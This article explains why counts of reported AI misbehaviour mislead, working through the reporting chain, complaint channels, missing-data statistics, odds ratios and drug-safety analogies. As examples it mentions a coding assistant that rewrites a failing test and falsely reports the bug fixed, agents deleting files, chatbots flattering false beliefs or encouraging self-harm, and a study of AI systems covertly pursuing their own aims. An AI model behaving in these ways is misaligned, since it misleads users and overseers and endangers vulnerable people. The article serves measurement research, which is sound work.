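# Non-random reporting of AI misbehaviour: telling differences in behaviour from differences in who reports

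## From an AI system's misbehaviour to a recorded report

People learn how AI systems misbehave in ordinary use largely from reports that other people chose to make. A user presses the thumbs-down button under a bad answer, a programmer posts a screenshot showing that an AI agent deleted the wrong files, or a family sues over a chatbot's replies to a teenager and newspapers cover the case. Developers, regulators and researchers count such reports and compare the counts across products, languages or years. These comparisons are misleading when people in one setting report a larger share of the misbehaviour they encounter than people in another. Reporting is then non-random, meaning that the chance of a misbehaviour being recorded depends on where it happened and what kind it was. If one product receives 200 complaints and another receives 50, the products may behave differently, or their users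 may differ only in how readily they report problems.

Here, a context is a setting in which people use an AI system, such as a product, a task, a language or a period of time. A channel is a route by which reports arrive. Misbehaviour is any output or action that falls short of a standard the analyst has fixed beforehand. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described a trade-off in counting injuries. A definition imposed from outside will miss some of what people mind, but people who define injury for themselves will put different things under one name. Comparing contexts requires the imposed definition, because otherwise a difference in what users object to would count as a difference in what the system did.

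### The steps a misbehaviour must pass

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The assistant rewrites the test so that it passes and tells the programmer that the bug is gone. Before this can appear in a count of misbehaviours, the programmer has to notice what happened, judge it wrong, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. Whoever collects the reports then has to accept this one.

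Before all that, someone has to use the system, and the system has to misbehave. A change in use alone can change a count substantially. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that US users' conversations with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share of the total fell from roughly 60% to a third. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot, but they show how a total and a rate can move in opposite directions. Dividing reports by uses corrects for this where someone knows the number of uses, but the later steps are harder to correct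 for.

Most cases may drop out because nobody notices the misbehaviour. Felstiner and his colleagues described how an injury becomes a legal dispute by "naming, blaming, claiming": a person perceives the injury, holds someone at fault for it, and asks that party for a remedy. Their example of naming was asbestosis, which became grounds for compensation only when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They argued that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and that most of the loss occurs at the early stages, before a court is involved. Some harms from AI are similarly hard to recognise. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. The programmer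 with the rewritten test is more likely to notice a problem, since the bug will probably come back.

A user can also see what the system did and like it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Among conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Anyone who counts thumbs-down ratings as evidence of misbehaviour would miss many of these cases because of the behaviour itself, a pattern statisticians call missing not at random.

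Users who object to an AI system's behaviour need a way to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many AI researchers did not know the existing options, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary users presumably know less. The forms have between 4 and 20 required fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Since many flaws affect several companies' models, someone who wants to inform every company may have to file the same report many times. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that informing a dozen organisations takes a day or more.

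In the last step, the recipient decides whether to accept the report. Google, for instance, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, as Longpre and colleagues note. A valid report sent to the wrong place can therefore go uncounted.

Public health has long dealt with a similar chain. A case of food poisoning enters US laboratory surveillance only if the patient seeks care, someone submits a specimen, the laboratory tests for the right pathogen and finds it, and the result reaches the health authorities, according to *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*. The study estimated total illness by multiplying the confirmed cases by a factor for each gap in the chain. That method needs a figure for every gap, and such figures are scarce for AI. Mengesha and colleagues describe six similar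 filters between a harm and an entry in a public database, and add that biases at successive filters multiply. Modest differences at a few steps can therefore produce a large difference at the end.

### The channels

Rating buttons are the reporting channel closest to the event, but most users ignore them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%. For deployed language models more generally, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5%, with tenfold to thirtyfold differences between groups of prompts. Some products also let users flag a whole conversation to the developer.

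Complaint forms take more effort and usually have a narrower scope. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain to the AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Complainants must identify themselves and describe an alleged infringement of the Act in detail. Someone who received dangerous advice from a chatbot would first have to work out whether that broke a law, and which one.

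Volunteers or software add cases to incident databases, and most of these cases have already appeared in the news. Public posts reach the record faster, but they come from an unusual group of people. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched the social network X for reports of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims, cautions that its cases probably over-represent dramatic behaviour and users who can recognise it, are free to share it and like to post. Professional developers often cannot publish their transcripts because of confidentiality.

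Legally required notices come from companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reporting alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public, partly because healthcare's voluntary systems missed incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must notify the authorities of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These companies must also give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. California's bill on frontier models, the most capable systems, gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. Members of the public can report through the same state portal as developers, according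 to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

A legal duty to report removes some of the reporter's discretion, but someone at the company still has to decide whether an event is serious enough. The AI Act does not make that threshold entirely clear, as Euractiv noted in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of a recent security incident at OpenAI and was in contact with the company, which had filed no formal report. A count of formal reports would have missed this incident even though the regulator knew about it.

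### True rate, reported rate and reporting probability

Three probabilities can summarise the chain. Let c be a context in which the system is used. For a single use in that context, let Y = 1 if the system misbehaved and Y = 0 if it did not. Let R = 1 if someone filed a report about that use and the channel, if it screens reports, accepted it. Otherwise, let R = 0.

- The true rate, p_c, is the share of uses in context c in which the system misbehaves, whether or not anyone reports it.
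- The reporting probability, r_c, is the chance that a misbehaviour in context c leads to a report. Everything from noticing to acceptance goes into this one number.
- The false-report probability, f_c, is the chance that a use without misbehaviour leads to a report, perhaps because the user pressed the wrong button or disliked a correct answer.

The reported rate is the number of reports from a context divided by the number of uses there. If each use yields at most one report, its expected value is the probability that R = 1. A reported use either involved misbehaviour or did not, so the law of total probability splits that value into two parts:

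P(R = 1 | c) = P(Y = 1 | c) × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, c) + P(Y = 0 | c) × P(R = 1 | Y = 0, c)

Written with the symbols above, this is the reporting identity:

**expected reports per use = p_c r_c + (1 − p_c) f_c**

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect diagnostic tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the place of r_c goes to sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, and the place of f_c to one minus specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives

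p_c = (reported rate − f_c) / (r_c − f_c)

The formula fails when r_c equals f_c, because people then report good and bad uses at the same rate and the number of reports holds no information about misbehaviour. Otherwise, anyone who knows r_c and f_c can calculate the true rate. A laboratory can estimate the equivalent numbers for a blood test by trying it on people whose condition it already knows. Usually nobody has run a comparable test of a complaint form or a thumbs-down button.

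The reporting probability can be high. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation authority's reporting systems. But aviation has many overlapping reporting systems for different groups of staff, and a bird strike is easy to identify.

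### A coding tool and a companion app

This hypothetical example compares a coding tool with a companion app for personal conversation, both built on the same AI system. Each product has 1,000,000 uses in a month, and the system misbehaves in 1% of them, or 10,000 times per product. The two groups of users differ only in that coding tool users are somewhat quicker to notice that something has gone wrong and to object to it. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to cases that passed the step above it.

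| Step | Coding tool | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| User notices | 50% | 25% |
| User judges it wrong | 80% | 40% |
| User knows a channel | 50% | 50% |
| User files a report | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Channel accepts the report | 80% | 80% |
| **Reporting probability (product)** | **2%** | **0.5%** |

With no false reports, the coding tool collects 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 reports and the companion app collects 10,000 × 0.005 = 50. The entire gap arises because companion users pass each of the first two steps half as often as coding users. A reader who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the system behaves four times worse when it writes code. A simpler complaint form in both products would raise both totals but leave the ratio at four to one.

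Differences in reporting can just as easily hide a real difference in behaviour. If the reporting probabilities stay the same but the companion app's true rate is 4%, it produces 40,000 misbehaviours and 200 reports. That is the same number of reports as the coding tool, although the app misbehaves four times as often. At a true rate of 2%, the app produces 100 reports, half as many as the coding tool, although it misbehaves twice as often.

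False reports also distort the comparison, because good uses far outnumber bad ones. If the true rate is again 1% in both products, and one good use in a thousand is mistakenly reported, each product's 990,000 good uses add 990 false reports. The totals become 1,190 for the coding tool and 1,040 for the other product, so the coding tool has only 14% more reports instead of four times as many. About five in six of its reports concern uses in which nothing went wrong.

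Now put the invented percentages aside and keep only what an analyst would normally have, 200 reports from a million uses. Even if every report is correct, the identity says only that p_c × r_c = 0.0002. A true rate of 0.02% fits, if users report every misbehaviour. So does a true rate of 100%, if they report one misbehaviour in 5,000. Comparing two contexts, a and b, leaves the same gap in knowledge, since without false reports

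reported rate in a / reported rate in b = (p_a / p_b) × (r_a / r_b)

and the reports supply only the left-hand side. A larger sample would measure that side more precisely without separating the two factors on the right. When reports disagree between contexts, then, what would show that the system itself behaves differently? Any answer needs either a measurement made outside the reports or an identifying assumption, meaning a claim that the data cannot check by themselves and without which they do not settle the question.

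## Why unreported cases cannot be assumed to resemble reported ones

An analyst who assumes that unreported uses resemble reported ones can apply the share of misbehaviour among reported uses to all uses. Statisticians have worked out when this assumption is safe, mostly for surveys in which some people leave answers blank. Their results apply fairly directly to ratings of AI systems, but much less well to complaints, because a complaint channel records almost only bad outcomes.

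### Rubin's three cases

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Here the missing data are values of Y (whether the system misbehaved), which the analyst learns only for uses with a record (R = 1). Statisticians now distinguish three cases by what the chance of a record depends on.

Suppose the coding tool and the companion app from before have a million uses each, and the system misbehaves in 1% of coding uses and 4% of companion uses, or 2.5% overall. The company asks some users whether they have a complaint about the answer they just received. Everyone it asks replies and judges correctly. R = 1 means the company has a reply, whether or not it is a complaint.

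Data are missing completely at random if every use has the same chance k of a record:

P(R = 1 | Y, c) = k

This holds if the company questions users after a random 1% of uses of either product. It gets 20,000 replies, and 2.5% of them are complaints, the same share as in the full two million uses, apart from chance variation.

Data are missing at random if the chance of a record may differ between contexts but, within a context, has nothing to do with the outcome:

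P(R = 1 | Y, c) = P(R = 1 | c)

Now the company asks after one in 50 coding uses and one in 200 companion uses. It receives 20,000 replies about the coding tool and 5,000 about the app, with about 200 complaints about each. Pooling them gives 400 complaints in 25,000 replies, or 1.6%, which is too low because most replies are about the coding tool, which has the lower complaint rate. But the rates for each product, 1% for the coding tool and 4% for the app, are still right, so the company can weight them by use and get back to 2.5%.

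Data are missing not at random if the outcome itself affects the chance of a record, even within a context:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1, c) ≠ P(R = 1 | Y = 0, c)

When the company stops asking and waits for people to complain, r_c ≠ f_c, because only people who got a bad answer have a reason to write in. Sorting the complaints by product cannot fix this, since the distortion occurs within each product.

The names are a little misleading, because data "missing at random" can have a strong pattern. Under Rubin's condition, as quoted in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), the probability of the observed gaps is "the same for all possible values of the missing data". The 2013 paper also points out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", and that later authors disagree on whether the condition covers only the gaps that occurred or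 every gap that could have occurred. The formulas above use the broader reading.

Whether outcomes are missing at random depends partly on what the analyst can see. Suppose paying users rate answers more often and encounter fewer errors, and that payment is the only reason ratings and errors are correlated. The company knows who pays and can analyse the two groups separately, so the outcomes are missing at random for the company, but they are missing not at random for an outside researcher who sees only the ratings.

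### What ratings leave out

Ratings and complaints leave different gaps in user feedback. A developer with a rating button has logs of the unrated uses and knows how many there were. Some satisfied users press thumbs-up, so the record also includes good outcomes. For ratings, R = 1 means that the user left a rating of either kind, and f_c is the chance that a user rates a good use, which is no longer an error.

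If users rate honestly, the developer observes two shares in each context:

thumbs-down per use = p_c r_c

thumbs-up per use = (1 − p_c) f_c

The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down are not enough to determine three unknowns: how often the system misbehaves, how often users rate bad uses, and how often they rate good ones. Suppose users in one context give 20 thumbs-down and 8 thumbs-up per 1,000 uses. The system could be misbehaving in 20% of uses, with users rating 10% of the bad uses and 1% of the good ones. It could also be misbehaving in 71% of uses, with users rating 2.8% of all uses, good or bad. An analyst who assumes that ratings are missing at random will arrive at 71%, but cannot test that assumption with the ratings alone.

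*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* shows how unrated answers can differ from rated ones by simulating user feedback on about 10,000 model answers that GPT-4 had already scored. By GPT-4's scores, 62% of the answers were satisfactory. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the simulated ratings put the figure at 26%. A model that assumed ratings were missing at random within each topic estimated only 36%, and its 95% interval excluded the true figure in all 50 repetitions. Yet it fitted the observed ratings about as well as a model with outside information on response habits, whose estimate was within 8 percentage points of the true figure in the main run. A good fit to the ratings therefore does not show that a model's assumption about the unrated answers is right.

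### Why complaint counts do not fix the true rate

When complaints are the only data, every recorded outcome is bad. If the unrecorded uses resembled the recorded ones, the system would have misbehaved every time. Nobody believes that, so it is inconsistent to treat complaint data as missing at random across all uses.

Complaints may not be a fair sample of misbehaviours, because users may report some kinds more often than others. Suppose a system produces 900 minor and 100 serious misbehaviours, and users report 1% of the minor ones and 18% of the serious ones. The developer receives 9 minor and 18 serious complaints, so two-thirds of the complaints are serious although only a tenth of the misbehaviours were. If every misbehaviour in a context had the same probability of being reported, r_c, the developer could learn from the complaints what a typical misbehaviour looks like, but still couldn't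 tell how many there were without knowing r_c.

A short proof shows that no analysis of the counts can supply it. Let a context have n uses, ignore false reports, and treat the uses as independent. Each use leads to a report with probability p_c r_c, so the probability of receiving exactly k reports is

P(k reports) = C(n, k) × (p_c r_c)^k × (1 − p_c r_c)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k uses out of n. The true rate and the reporting probability appear only as a product. Multiply p_c by any number t, divide r_c by the same t, and the probability of every possible count stays exactly the same, as long as both remain between 0 and 1. No estimate or test based on the count can tell the two versions apart.

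Here are two such pairs for a million uses:

| | True rate p_c | Reporting probability r_c | Misbehaviours | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misbehaviour, frequent reporting | 0.1% | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Common misbehaviour, rare reporting | 10% | 0.2% | 100,000 | 200 |

Splitting the counts by language, month or user group doesn't help, because each count still combines the rate of misbehaviour with the rate of reporting. If reports can be false, even 200 complaints per million uses could come from a system that never misbehaves. For incident databases and public posts, the analyst often doesn't even know n, the number of uses.

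The coding tool's 200 reports and the companion app's 50 are therefore compatible with the coding tool having a true rate anywhere from 5,000 times lower to 20,000 times higher than the companion app's. These are worst-case bounds, and only information about reporting can narrow them.

### Why more data does not help

People tend to trust large datasets, and a popular AI product can collect a great many ratings. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far size can make up for selective recording. Let N be the number of uses and n the number with a recorded outcome. The error is the average of Y among the recorded uses minus its average among all uses. A line of algebra turns this into the covariance of R and Y divided by the share recorded, n/N. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

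**error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ**

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Quality is ρ, the correlation across all uses between being recorded and having a bad outcome. Quantity depends on the share of uses recorded, not on n alone. Difficulty is σ, the standard deviation of the outcome, which is zero if every use turns out the same way. If the recorded outcomes are correct, the identity holds exactly, however the records were made.

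Meng also expresses ρ for a yes-or-no outcome through the gap between the two recording probabilities. Substituting that expression gives

error = (r_c − f_c) × p_c (1 − p_c) / (share of uses recorded)

In the rating example with a true rate of 20%, this error is 0.09 × 0.16 / 0.028, or 51 percentage points, which is why the rate in the ratings was 71%. The formula does not include the number of uses, so the error stays at 51 points whether the developer has 28 ratings from 1,000 uses or 28,000 from a million. More ratings only reduce the random scatter around the wrong answer. Judged by mean squared error, all 28,000 ratings give a worse estimate of the true rate than one randomly chosen use whose outcome the developer checks.

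A smaller correlation between responding and the answer given can also make a large sample inaccurate. Using a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. If polls with that correlation reached 1% of eligible voters, or some 2.3 million people, their average would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Roughly 0.95% of Trump's supporters would have responded, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The conventional margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic one would be about 5.

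An analyst cannot detect this defect from the sample alone either, because everyone in it has R = 1, and estimating a correlation with R requires people with R = 0 as well. The analyst needs the true figure from another source. Such sources are rare, but one existed for US vaccination in 2021, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses nationally. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count.

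| Survey | Answers | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | Range if the CDC count is off by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, came closest, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly answers were less informative than 10 answers from a simple random sample. Small surveys were not always accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos had put more effort into recruitment, drawing people from a list of postal addresses and providing internet access to those without it. The Census survey weighted its answers by observed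 traits, including education and race, but this did not remove the bias, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

### Levels and comparisons

The vaccination surveys all tried to measure a level, but someone comparing contexts may need only a difference, and a bias that affects both sides equally might cancel. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, made this argument in defence of the Delphi–Facebook survey, which they helped run. They had designed it to detect trends and local outbreaks, and argued that it could do so despite a bias that stays fixed or changes slowly. By early May, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking. A random sample of ten people could not rank fifty states at all, and matching the survey's ranking would have taken nearly 4,000 even in late March,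 when the survey performed close to its worst.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the survey estimated changes and differences in vaccination more accurately than overall rates, but still with some bias. In the Indian version, about 25,000 answers a week gave as much information as a random sample of 2 for estimating how many adults had received a vaccine, and as much as a random sample of about 1,900 for estimating the weekly change. In the United States, the survey's estimate of the gap between men and women was typically off by 3 percentage points, compared with 18 for the overall rate, but it consistently underestimated the gap.

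Bradley and colleagues object that the bias changed over time. Delphi–Facebook's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results. They found a typical error of 0.7 points in the US weekly change, and errors of that size would add up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks they studied if they all pointed the same way. A comparison between adjacent weeks can therefore be quite good even when a comparison across months is poor. For an AI product, this week's ratings are probably more fairly compared with last week's than with those of another product, whose users have different habits.

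### What survives: the odds ratio

Even when users in two contexts have the same rating habits, the errors differ in percentage points. Suppose the system misbehaves in 20% of uses in context a and 10% in context b, and users in both rate 10% of bad uses and 1% of good ones.

| Per 1,000 uses | Context a | Context b |
|---|---|---|
| Bad uses | 200 | 100 |
| Good uses | 800 | 900 |
| Bad uses rated | 20 | 10 |
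| Good uses rated | 8 | 9 |
| **Bad share of ratings** | **71%** | **53%** |

Both percentages are far too high. The gap between them is 19 points instead of 10, and their ratio is about 1.4 instead of 2. The odds ratio, however, does not change. Among all uses, the odds (the number of bad uses divided by the number of good ones) are 200/800 = 0.25 in context a and 100/900 = 0.11 in context b, a ratio of 2.25. Among rated uses, they are 20/8 = 2.5 and 10/9 = 1.11, which is also a ratio of 2.25.

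If users rate a fraction r of the bad uses and a fraction f of the good ones, the odds of a bad use among rated uses are the true odds multiplied by r/f. If r/f is the same in both contexts, it cancels when the analyst divides one context's odds by the other's, so the odds ratio is unchanged. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit ill and healthy people at very different rates. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) explains that these studies use odds ratios mainly because odds ratios do not depend on the overall frequency of the outcome, which the sampling may distort.

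Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, show that a large sample also gives the right odds ratio when the chance of a record is one factor for the context multiplied by another for the outcome. This holds even though the outcomes are missing not at random. If users in context a rate everything three times as often, the developer collects 60 bad and 24 good ratings there, and the odds remain 2.5.

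The odds ratio does not give the true rates. An odds ratio of 2.25 fits misbehaviour rates of 20% and 10%, but also 69% and 50%. When misbehaviour is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the true rates (2% against 1% gives 2.02). It cannot be calculated from complaints alone, because the calculation also needs a count of good uses.

### How the odds ratio fails

Once context changes how people report bad uses relative to good ones, the cancellation stops working. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof of the general formula, which in the present notation reads

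observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (r_a / f_a) / (r_b / f_b)

The last part equals 1 if r/f is the same in both contexts. Otherwise, the observed odds ratio differs from the true one by that factor. In the example of the coding tool and the companion app, coding users reported misbehaviour four times as often because they were quicker to notice it and to object. If both groups rate good answers equally often, the observed odds ratio is four times the true one, so two products that behave identically appear to differ by a factor of four. Differences in finding the button and bothering to press it may cancel because those steps affect good and bad uses alike, but differences in noticing and objecting do not cancel because they affect only the bad uses.

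A greater general willingness to rate in one context also distorts the odds ratio, unless it multiplies the chances of rating bad and good uses by the same factor. If the true rates of misbehaviour are again 20% in context a and 10% in context b, but users in context a rate an additional two in every hundred uses, good or bad, they rate 12% of bad uses and 3% of good ones. That yields 24 bad ratings and 24 good ones per 1,000 uses, while context b yields 10 bad and 9 good. The observed odds ratio falls to 0.9, so the context with twice the misbehaviour looks slightly better.

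Jiang and Ding show that in cases like this an analyst can at least know the direction of the error. If misbehaviour and context a each raise the chance of a rating, and together raise it by no more than the sum of their separate effects, the observed odds ratio cannot exceed the true one. An observed value of 1.5 would then mean that context a is worse, probably by more than it appears. But this condition fails if people notice misbehaviour more quickly in context a, because bad uses there become more likely to be rated while good uses do not.

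Reducing behaviour to a yes or a no creates two further problems. First, whether people report a misbehaviour may depend on how serious it is, not only on whether it passed the analyst's threshold. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examined this for health data and found that the odds ratio becomes biased even when context and severity affect recording independently. The bias was very small when severity only weakly influenced recording, and grew as that influence strengthened and more data went missing. Second, ratings may be wrong. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that flatters a false belief, a bad use is recorded as a good one, and no result in this section applies without a further correction.

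The ratings alone do not show whether r/f is the same in both contexts. They provide four observed shares, thumbs-down and thumbs-up for each context, but there are six unknowns, a true rate and two rating probabilities for each. Assuming that r/f is equal removes one unknown, which is enough to calculate the odds ratio but not the true rates. Whether the assumption is plausible depends on how people in the two contexts notice, judge and report what the system does.

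## What makes reporting differ between contexts

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how much reporting probabilities can differ. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can choose to send regulators reports of suspected side effects, known as spontaneous reports. Researchers sometimes estimate how many side effects go unreported by looking for them intensively and comparing the counts. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, which puts the typical reporting probability, r_c, at about 6%. In the middle half of the studies, r_c ranged from 2% to 18%. Two settings at the ends of that range would differ ninefold in reports even if patients suffered side effects equally often. Some of the spread presumably comes from differences in the studies' methods, but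 it is too wide to treat r_c as a constant.

Some causes of these differences change only r_c in the reporting identity, while others also change the false-report probability, f_c. Rules about what a channel accepts affect the recording step and can change both probabilities.

### Visibility and severity

If a coding agent deletes a folder, the user will notice that it is missing, but a chatbot that flatters a mistaken belief leaves no such evidence, and the user may well enjoy the answer. Visibility therefore raises r_c but has little effect on f_c, so an odds ratio cannot cancel it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health professionals, and 43 of the 55 who had never reported a side effect said they would have done so if they had recognised one. They may be right, but some of their patients probably had side effects that they did not recognise.

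Severity usually raises r_c too, though less dependably than expected. In five of the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, doctors had reported about 5% of all side effects and 20% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, even serious side effects had only a 5% chance of being reported. Even among severe skin reactions, reporting can vary widely with the setting. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's national programme received reports over six years on 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients.

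Where severity affects reporting, two contexts can differ in r_c even if their users respond to any given failure in the same way. Suppose users everywhere report 5% of minor misbehaviours and 20% of serious ones. If a tenth of a coding tool's misbehaviours are serious, its r_c is 6.5%. If half of a medical chatbot's are serious, its r_c is 12.5%, so it receives nearly twice as many reports per misbehaviour. An analyst who can grade the reports by severity can compare the contexts within each grade, but has to assume that users in both contexts report misbehaviours of that grade at the same rate.

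### Blame, knowledge and fear

A user who notices a bad outcome must still connect it with the AI system. This is easy when an agent deletes a file and the log shows the command. It is harder when someone follows a chatbot's career advice and regrets it a year later, because the advice is one possible cause among many. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why professionals fail to report. In 22 of them, an average of about a third of respondents gave as a reason that it was nearly impossible to be sure which drug had caused a reaction. Such doubts lower r_c. Users who mistakenly blame the AI system for a network fault or their own typing error raise f_c.

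Knowing where to complain affects r_c and f_c more evenly, so it may cancel in an odds ratio. In 56 of the 65 studies, professionals gave a lack of knowledge, including not knowing how or where to report, as a reason for not reporting. In 55, they gave a lack of time, effort or interest. These counts include every study that found the reason at all. On average, only 38% of respondents cited a lack of knowledge and 33% a lack of time, effort or interest. The answers were also self-reported, and none of the 65 studies adequately described the people who did not respond to the survey.

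Products can come with instructions for reporting problems. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) note in *The Weber Effect* that since 2008, US law has required drug advertisements aimed at consumers to encourage them to report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to say how. Who reports can also differ widely between products in the same database. In their data, health professionals filed 90% of the reports on darunavir, an HIV drug, but under 4% of those on a cholesterol pill combining niacin and simvastatin. Personal traits seem to matter less than one might think. García-Abeijon and colleagues found years of experience cited as an influence in only 8 of the 65 studies and sex in only 4, although studies of doctors and pharmacists are a weak guide to chatbot users.

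Fear lowers r_c most where a report would expose the reporter. A programmer who lost a database after approving an agent's plan without reading it has a reason to restore the backup without telling anyone. Professionals mentioned fear of a lawsuit in 19 of the 65 studies. Some reporting systems try to remove this fear. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 US systems. Among them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System stands out because it shields reporters from civil liability and from penalties such as losing a flying certificate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, offers reporters no formal protection.

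Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary reporting scheme meant for learning would fail if reports went to an agency that could fine companies for what they disclosed. But the prospect of a lawsuit can increase reporting, because people who hope for compensation have a reason to document what happened to them. Stricter liability can therefore raise or lower the number of reports, depending on who files them.

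### Publicity and the thyroxine scare

Publicity can change people's willingness to report within days. Drug-safety researchers use the term "stimulated reporting" for a rise in reports that comes from publicity or a warning rather than from more events. In their best-known case, about 70,000 New Zealanders took the hormone thyroxine for an underactive thyroid, almost all of them as a tablet called Eltroxin. In 2007 the manufacturer moved production to another country and changed the inactive ingredients, which made the tablets look different. The active ingredient stayed the same. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine in some 30 years. After the change, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months.

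The timing of the reports suggests that media coverage increased reporting. By 4 August 2008 the centre had 462 reports, and 419 of them had arrived after press coverage in mid-June, according to bpac, a New Zealand organisation that advises doctors on prescribing. Reporting also varied with local coverage, although patients in all the regions compared were taking the same tablets. Auckland, where the local media paid the story little attention, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. Three regions whose newspapers covered it heavily had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports, or about 3.6 times as many per head as Auckland.

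*Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012) compared daily reports from the month before each of three television stories with those from the month after.

| Television story | Median reports per day, month before | Median reports per day, month after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 (within chance variation) |

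After the first television story, reports of the symptoms it had mentioned rose more than reports in general. After the second, only reports of symptoms mentioned on television rose significantly. Radio programmes and online forums were discussing the tablets in the same months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from television's. Still, the match between the symptoms mentioned on television and those reported is hard to explain without the broadcasts.

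It is less clear what the publicity changed. Patients may have blamed the tablets for aches they would have had anyway, which would be a rise in f_c. Expecting harm may also have caused real symptoms (a nocebo effect). In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue that the coverage led patients to report reactions that the system would normally have missed, since most side effects go unreported. That would be a rise in r_c and an improvement in reporting.

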